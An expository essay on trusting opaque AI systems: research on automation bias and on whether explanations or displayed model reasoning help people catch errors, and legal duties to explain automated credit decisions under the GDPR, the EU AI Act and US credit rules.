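In their 2026 paper on opaque systems, Wood and Rebera argue that rules and technical explanations will never be enough, and that users also need good judgment, which comes from experience and character. Most of their examples are military. For example, a targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss that he is bathing, a detail that might make a human soldier hesitate to shoot.

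They compare a skilled operator with an animal handler, who learns to recognise subtle signs of what the animal is about to do. An operator can likewise learn what a system does well and when it is close to its limits, without knowing how it works inside. This is a form of reliabilism in which the evidence is the operator's own experience.

Personal experience reveals common failures but often misses rare ones. If the error rate is 0.1%, someone who checks 20 outputs a day for 30 days has a 55% chance of never seeing a mistake, and she may become overconfident as a result. An animal handler also works with the same animal for years, while an operator may have to build up experience again after a software update.

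Wood and Rebera do not recommend relying on experience alone. By default, they would not deploy an opaque system unless it clearly improves matters. They argue that judgment is limited and that fatigue and overload use it up, so a commander should consider an opaque system when she would otherwise run out of judgment for the decisions that need it most. For example, she might let it intercept incoming missiles and keep other decisions for herself. If she knows little about the system, she should limit where and for how long it operates, and if she lacks even a minimal understanding of it, she should not use it.

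This is sensible advice, although Wood and Rebera support it with argument and examples, not experiments. But a commander has the most reason to hand over a task when she is exhausted, which is also when she is least able to judge whether the system can handle it. Commanders would therefore do better to make as many of these decisions as possible in advance.

### Trusting the people who tested it

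Most users never see the tests that are supposed to justify their trust. A doctor who reads that a model got all 3,000 test cases right has to trust that the company reported the result truthfully and left nothing out. Suppose the model's true error rate is 0.1%, and the company tests it on 20 separate sets of 3,000 cases. The model has about a 64% chance of getting at least one set entirely right. If the company publishes only that result, the report's conclusion will be misleading even though every number in it is accurate.

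Trusting a company involves more than trusting its product. Durán and a co-author review a debate among philosophers about whether trusting an AI system requires some "extra factor" beyond reliability. When people trust one another, the extra factor might be goodwill or a sense of obligation. It is hard to see how a diagnostic model could have either, and a patient can say that she relies on the model, as she would on a thermometer, without leaving anything out. But the model's makers can have obligations, and can fail to meet them by hiding bad results or changing the model without telling anyone.

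A company's honesty doesn't determine whether its model is reliable or how easily the model's answers can be checked. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that people responsible for using a computational system can't just assume its results are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences. A hospital that can't inspect a model can still test it on several hundred of its own cases, kept secret from the company, and repeat the test after every update.

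## How people rely on systems they cannot see into

A hospital that has tested a model on its own cases knows roughly how often the model is wrong, but its doctors must still decide for each patient whether to follow it. A doctor over-relies on the model when she accepts wrong advice and under-relies on it when she rejects correct advice. Her reliance is calibrated if she avoids both errors.

Suppose a system is right in 85 of 100 cases. Someone who always follows it scores 85. Someone who corrects 10 of its 15 errors but wrongly rejects 5 of its right answers scores:

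85 + 10 − 5 = 90

The user makes ten mistakes about when to follow the system and still does better than the system alone. Counting how often she follows it wouldn't reveal this, because someone who rejected 15 answers at random would accept 85, just as she does. On yes-or-no questions, he would score only about 74.5, because most of the answers he rejected would have been right. When a question has more than two possible answers, a user who notices an error still has to find the right answer to get the point.

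Asking people how much they trust a system cannot replace this kind of scoring. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. The two can differ, for example when a nurse distrusts a program that her hospital requires her to use but still follows it.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system didn't prompt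 them.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

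Dratsch's figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done alone. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below baseline.

Doctors may also rely too little on AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. The physicians with access may have rejected good advice or asked the model poor questions. A later trial found a modest improvement from the same kind of help, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot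 in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

### Whether seeing the model helps people catch its errors

The case for readable models assumes that people who can see how a model works will notice when it goes wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a simple formula that added, for example, $350,000 for each bathroom. Some participants could see the formula, while others saw only its predictions, which were the same for everyone.

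People who saw a version with only two inputs were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of a version with eight inputs. On ordinary apartments this was under-reliance, since participants would have done better on average by simply accepting the model's price. In the first experiment, those who saw the two-input formula also reported more confidence in the model, although they followed it no more closely. (The difference in confidence was small, and it did not reappear clearly in the second experiment.)

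The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it much too high because the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't.

The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd layout, and their later experiments support this. When participants estimated every price before encountering the model, those who saw the formula corrected the model's errors as well as the others. When the researchers included a message about the unusual combination of rooms, the difference between the groups also largely disappeared.

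The visible formula did help the researchers, who chose the odd apartments by reading it and working out where it would fail. A readable model may therefore help someone looking for its weaknesses in advance more than someone using it to make a decision.

Other experiments had seemed to show that explanations improve decisions, but in those experiments the AI alone was more accurate than people using it. In a test on fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people helped by the AI 74.6%. In that situation, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often tends to raise their score, even if it doesn't help them tell right advice from wrong.

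In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) therefore chose questions that the AI answered about as accurately as people did. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the test questions.

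On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they were right 89% of the time without explanations and 88% with standard explanations. Explanations did not significantly improve their combined accuracy in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, it made people 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of the AI's mistakes were easy to spot.

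### Reading a language model's reasoning

A language model's explanation is usually a fluent argument, which may be more persuasive than highlighted words. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to act as hiring managers with advice from a Gemini model. In the second half of the experiment, participants also saw a rating of each candidate's personality fit, which mattered more than either education or experience. The researchers told them that the model didn't have this rating.

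In that half, participants who saw no reasoning agreed with the model in 77.3% of their final decisions, compared with 81.3% for those who saw brief reasoning and 81.7% for those who saw extensive reasoning. The personality rating improved accuracy by 18.2% for people who saw no reasoning but by only 15.0% for those who saw extensive reasoning. Part of that gap may be due to higher starting accuracy, because the researchers say that displayed reasoning had modestly raised accuracy in the first half. The increase in agreement is stronger evidence that the reasoning persuaded people to give too little weight to information only they had.

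*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations made people follow the AI more often, largely when its predictions were wrong, and that people's overall accuracy hardly changed. The breakdown by right and wrong predictions was exploratory and needs further testing.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates answers to difficult science and mathematics questions that most of them couldn't solve. Half of the answers were wrong. Each group of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation:

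| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that showing people a model's reasoning makes them accept its answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures don't support this for the full reasoning, which barely changed how often people accepted wrong answers. Presenting both sides gave the best result on wrong answers, but each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so a difference of 7 points could easily be due to chance.

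Participants most often rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it after the answer was given. They were judging how plausible the argument was, not how faithfully it described the AI's reasoning.

People's preferences are a poor guide to which format of reasoning helps them find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5 solutions in six formats, with a single error planted in some of the solutions. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but plain step-by-step reasoning was better for finding the errors. The preferred formats also led participants to report errors in correct solutions more often.

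### Radiologists who saw the reasoning

The best evidence in favour of displayed reasoning comes from professionals. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases. Some worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or with step-by-step reasoning.

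Accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher with step-by-step reasoning than without AI, and 7.2 points higher than with a diagnosis alone. This contradicts any general claim that explanations don't help. It is less certain that the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors. GPT-4 itself was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, so one group received slightly better advice. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained when the researchers adjusted for this statistically, but not when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. (That comparison used fewer cases and left out those where the format had changed GPT-4's answer.)

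When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed GPT-4 30.4% of the time if it gave step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% if it gave little or no explanation. When it gave a list of possible diagnoses, they followed the wrong first choice 80% of the time. So listing alternatives is not enough to prevent over-reliance, perhaps because radiologists have no particular reason to doubt the first entry when every entry comes with a reason.

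### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

The results may conflict because explanations differ in how easily people can use them to check an answer. Lim and colleagues cite Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help only when users can actually verify the answer, and a finding by Vasconcelos and colleagues that people verify only when the effort is low enough. If a check catches every error, checking saves time when:

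time to check + error rate × time to do the task < time to do the task

Suppose a task takes 10 minutes by hand and the system is wrong 15% of the time. Using the system and checking each answer is faster than working by hand only if a check takes less than 8.5 minutes. At 1 minute per check, a user spends 100 minutes checking 100 answers and 150 minutes redoing the 15 wrong ones, instead of 1,000 minutes doing everything by hand. At 9 minutes per check, doing everything by hand would be faster.

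A long explanation can take more effort to check. In the experiments in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people found the raw reasoning of the model DeepSeek-R1 harder to interpret and more mentally demanding than summaries or explanations written afterwards. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to reduce the effort by having a model divide its solution into self-contained steps. Each step includes its goal, assumptions and result, and users can click to see which earlier steps it depends on. Users rated this format as more useful and easier to use than ordinary reasoning. These ratings are promising, but Lim's results are a reason to also count the errors people catch.

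Other designs are meant to reduce over-reliance directly. According to Palod and colleagues, a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. In the same study, people relied less on wrong answers when they were given sources or could see inconsistencies. Bansal's team presented the case for a second answer only when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve.

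Making people more suspicious in general may not help. If a warning leads someone to correct five more of the AI's errors but also to reject five more of its right answers, their overall accuracy stays the same. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Bo and colleagues in which several interventions reduced over-reliance without improving people's ability to tell when to follow the AI.

In Raees and Papangelis's review, interventions improved calibrated reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. These counts don't show how large the effects were, and the studies measured reliance in different ways. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so the results are weak evidence about experts.

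### Checking an automated report

Suppose an AI agent reads a company's 5,000 customer complaints and writes a report that blames slow deliveries for a fall in sales. An analyst can check some parts of the report against a source in a few minutes, but can check other parts only by repeating some of the agent's work.

| Item in the report | How to check it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
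| A quotation from a complaint | Open the complaint | It may be untypical |
| A percentage worked out from two counts | Recalculate it | The counts may be wrong |
| The number of complaints about deliveries | Label a random sample by hand | The sample may miss a rare kind of error |
| The estimated effect of delays on sales | Rerun the code, then repeat the analysis with other reasonable methods | The data may omit another cause |
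| A statement that no complaint mentions damaged packaging | Search all the complaints again | The new search may miss unusual wording |

A correct quotation is easy to confirm, but it is little evidence of whether slow deliveries reduced sales. An analyst who checks ten quotations and finds them all accurate could easily become too confident in the estimate on the next page. The statement about packaging can lead to an error of omission, because when a report leaves out a problem, the reader has no link to check.

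People who check only a few items can miss errors, even when each item is easy to check. If a report cites 40 figures and 2 of them are wrong, an analyst who checks 10 at random has a 44% chance of finding at least one error. She should therefore first check every figure that would change the conclusion if it were wrong.

She may also have information that the agent lacks, for example that the company's main warehouse closed for two weeks in May. She could rerun the analysis without those two weeks and see whether the estimate changes. This is a better safeguard than writing down the closure and its likely effect on sales before reading the agent's reasoning, which is sensible but may not be enough. Participants in Chen's hiring experiment recorded their own decision before they saw the model's, and displayed reasoning still made them agree with the model more.

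## What explanation the law requires

An analyst can rerun an AI agent's code, but a person whom a bank refuses a loan can't rerun the bank's model. She depends on what the law obliges the bank to tell her. Suppose the bank bought a neural network that predicts each applicant's risk of default, and it refuses anyone above 10%. The network puts her risk at 12%. The developer doesn't know how the network arrived at that figure. It has only Shapley values, calculated after the fact, which divide the gap between her 12% and the average applicant's 6% among her details:

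| Detail | Percentage points added to her risk |
|---|---|
| Two missed payments | +3.0 |
| Income of €28,000 | +1.8 |
| One year at her address | +1.7 |
| Everything else | −0.5 |
| Total | +6.0 |

### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation can make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

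Lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, because it mentions such an explanation only in its introductory recitals, which aren't binding on their own. The EU's highest court settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which recognizes "a genuine right" to an explanation.

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, referred to as CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment to CK. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her more than it already had. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Austrian court found that this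 explanation was inadequate and that the company had infringed the GDPR.

CK then tried to have that ruling enforced, but the city of Vienna refused because it found that the company had told her enough. By then there were signs that the company had given her untrue information. The score it had sent her indicated very good credit, but the actual assessment had led the operator to refuse her.

A Viennese court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the formula gave CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted the company to provide a list of the scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

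The Court of Justice held instead that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible. For the same reason, the bank in our example couldn't satisfy the GDPR by sending the applicant a file of the network's weights. The Court also held that a complicated calculation does not relieve anyone of the duty to explain it, so the bank couldn't refuse on the ground that its network is too complex.

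The Court suggested that the Viennese court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is very helpful to a bank with an opaque model, because it can find out by changing one detail at a time and running the network again. It needs no mechanism explanation, and it doesn't even need the weights if the developer lets it submit altered applications. For our applicant, the results might be:

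| Change, with everything else the same | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | Refuse |
| No missed payments | 10.4% | Refuse |
| Income of €34,000 | 9.8% | Lend |
| Five years at her address | 9.6% | Lend |

Her missed payments have the largest Shapley value, but she would still have been refused the loan without them. Both can be true because a Shapley value averages over many combinations of details, most of them unlike hers, while the rerun changes only her missed payments. The developer's attributions therefore can't replace the explanation the Court suggested.

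Even with the reruns, the bank may not have met its duty. The judgment requires an explanation that lets CK understand which of her data the company used. The Court's press release, Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), isn't binding, but it adds "and how they have been used", which is harder to explain for a network. The bank can truthfully say that the network learned from past loans, list its inputs and show what would have changed the result, but it can't state the principles by which the network combined those inputs. If a national court decided that "principles actually applied" means more than the Court suggested, the bank would struggle to comply.

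The bank also has some choice over which explanation to give. Either more income or a longer stay at her address would have been enough to change the decision, and with 40 details there may be dozens of such changes, or combinations of them. The court didn't specify which ones a company must report, so the bank could leave out the one most likely to provoke a complaint.

A bank might try to avoid the duty by having an employee approve each refusal, since the GDPR's rules cover only decisions based *solely* on automated processing. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion on the EU's AI Act, explain that the employee must have the training and authority to depart from the machine's proposal. On a common reading, however, the rules stopped applying once a person actually reviewed each case, even if automation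 bias led that person to agree with the machine. In 2023 the Court narrowed this gap by holding, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company's choice depends heavily on the score.

### When the developer claims a trade secret

The developer may object that even a partial explanation would reveal how its product works. Under the 2025 ruling, neither the developer nor the bank can refuse on that ground alone. Whoever must provide the information has to give the disputed material to a court or the data protection authority, which weighs the applicant's rights against the trade secret and decides how much she may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because a court or authority must weigh the interests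 in each case.

A judge couldn't learn from the weights alone why the network scored the applicant at 12%, but could appoint an expert to rerun the network and check whether the bank's explanation is true. The applicant can't do that herself.

### Two duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. In the case of the refused loan, Article 13 sets out what the developer must tell the bank, and Article 86 sets out what the bank must tell the applicant.

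According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, developers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include the system's accuracy, any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. "Where applicable", they must also describe what the system can do to help explain its output.

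The developer can probably meet most of this without explaining the model's mechanism. To interpret a score of 12%, the bank needs to know whether about 12 in 100 borrowers with that score default, and whether this also holds for the self-employed or for recent immigrants. Tests can establish both. It is less certain whether a network that nobody can explain is "sufficiently transparent", although the words "where applicable" suggest that the Act doesn't require every system to come with a means of explaining its output.

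Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies when someone uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The right extends to some decisions that a person makes with an AI system's help. Wendehorst and Dorffner think it covers any use of a system capable of substantially influencing the outcome, though a recital describes the right as applying to decisions based mainly on the system's output.

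The bank can easily explain the system's role, for example by saying that an employee saw the 12% score and could have overruled it but did not. The "main elements of the decision" are less clear. If they are just the score and the 10% limit, the bank can state them in a sentence. If they include what produced the score, the bank must again rely on reruns and attributions. The second reading seems better, because the same recital says that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and knowing only that the score exceeded the limit gives them little to act on.

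Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already gives her the same right. An article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the GDPR may therefore limit Article 86's practical impact. Article 86 should matter most when an employee makes the final decision.

### Whether Article 86 is in force

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with a law known as the Digital Omnibus. The high-risk rules, including Article 13, will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

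The Digital Omnibus did not postpone Article 86. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it keeps the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. The European Commission's copy, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, marks no change to the article's wording.

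For now, though, the right may have little effect. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, is in the postponed part of the Act. The bank could argue that no system will legally be high-risk until December 2027. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring. Wendehorst and Dorffner, writing before the Omnibus, report that most commentators already thought the exceptions in Article 6 also limited Article 86. That view supports the bank's argument because it ties the right to the postponed rules.

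The amended Article 111 could have a longer effect. It applies the Act to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules begin only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Taken literally, the article means a private bank that installs its network in 2026 and never significantly changes its design would never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Courts would have to decide whether retraining a network on new data counts as a significant change in its design.

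The applicant's GDPR right does not depend on these dates. The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU's institutions were still negotiating them after the Omnibus took effect.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific, principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Saying that her score was too low isn't enough. But under the official commentary on the regulation, the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that one year was too short.

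This duty requires less than the European one, and a bank can meet it without a mechanism explanation. Our applicant's letter could list missed payments, income and length of residence, which have the three largest Shapley values. But those may not be the true principal reasons. Missed payments have the largest Shapley value, yet the reruns show that the bank would have refused her even without them.

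The commentary lets lenders choose the reasons in more than one way. For example, a lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants or for people who only just passed. But regulators had in mind systems that give each factor its own points. In a neural network, the effect of one factor can depend on all the others, so its share in the decision is harder to determine.

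In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the rule, said that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It warned that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. In 2023 it added that a lender can't choose the closest reason on the Bureau's sample form if that wasn't the actual reason.

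The Bureau withdrew both documents in May 2025. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* (2025) lists the first as withdrawn, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second. The Bureau said the withdrawals were not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

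Lenders must still give specific reasons, because withdrawing the guidance didn't repeal the statute or Regulation B. But an applicant who argues that the bank's model is too opaque to supply accurate reasons can no longer cite current guidance from the regulator to support her, though in Europe she can cite a ruling of the Court of Justice.

### Plausible stories and the right to object

Critics worry that a duty to explain will lead companies to produce plausible stories. Rudin, who argues for readable models, has complained that the GDPR is unclear about whether an explanation must be accurate or faithful to the model. CK's experience supports this complaint, since Dun & Bradstreet appears to have told her something untrue. A company has a reason to prefer a convincing story to a true one, because customers are less likely to complain if the explanation seems sensible.

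The 2025 ruling addresses part of this criticism because it requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied", which rules out an invented one, however sensible it sounds. The Viennese court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to check that the explanation was true, but the Court of Justice of the European Union did not include that requirement in its answer. She can check that her personal data are correct, but to test the explanation, she would probably need a court or a regulator to examine the model.

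Defenders of these duties reply that their purpose is to help people contest decisions, not to teach them how a model works. The Court says this is the main purpose of the GDPR right. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumers' organisation, argues that explanations under Article 86 must also let people challenge decisions effectively. Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), an Austrian government guide for businesses, notes that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

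This is a good reason not to demand a full account of the computation, but it doesn't justify an unfaithful explanation, which leads people to contest the wrong thing. Suppose the two missed payments on our applicant's file belong to someone else. If the bank tells her only that missed payments counted most against her, she may spend weeks getting the file corrected and then be refused again, at 10.4%. If the bank also gives her the results of the reruns, she will know that correcting the file isn't enough, and can ask why one year at an address should count against someone who moved for a new job.

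An explanation of one decision is much less useful for showing discrimination. If the network counts a short stay at an address against applicants, it may reject recent immigrants more often, but our applicant can't discover that from reruns of her own application. Someone has to compare the network's decisions and errors across many applicants. Those applicants' data are personal too, and under the Court's ruling a company that wants to protect the data must give them to the authority or court, which decides what she may see.

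The bank also has to be able to rerun the network that assessed the applicant. More than five years passed between the Austrian court's finding in CK's favour and the ruling of the Court of Justice. A developer might replace a credit model several times in that time, and the new version could give the same applicant a different score for different reasons. Unless the bank keeps her application and the developer keeps the version that assessed it, nobody will be able to find out what would have changed the decision.
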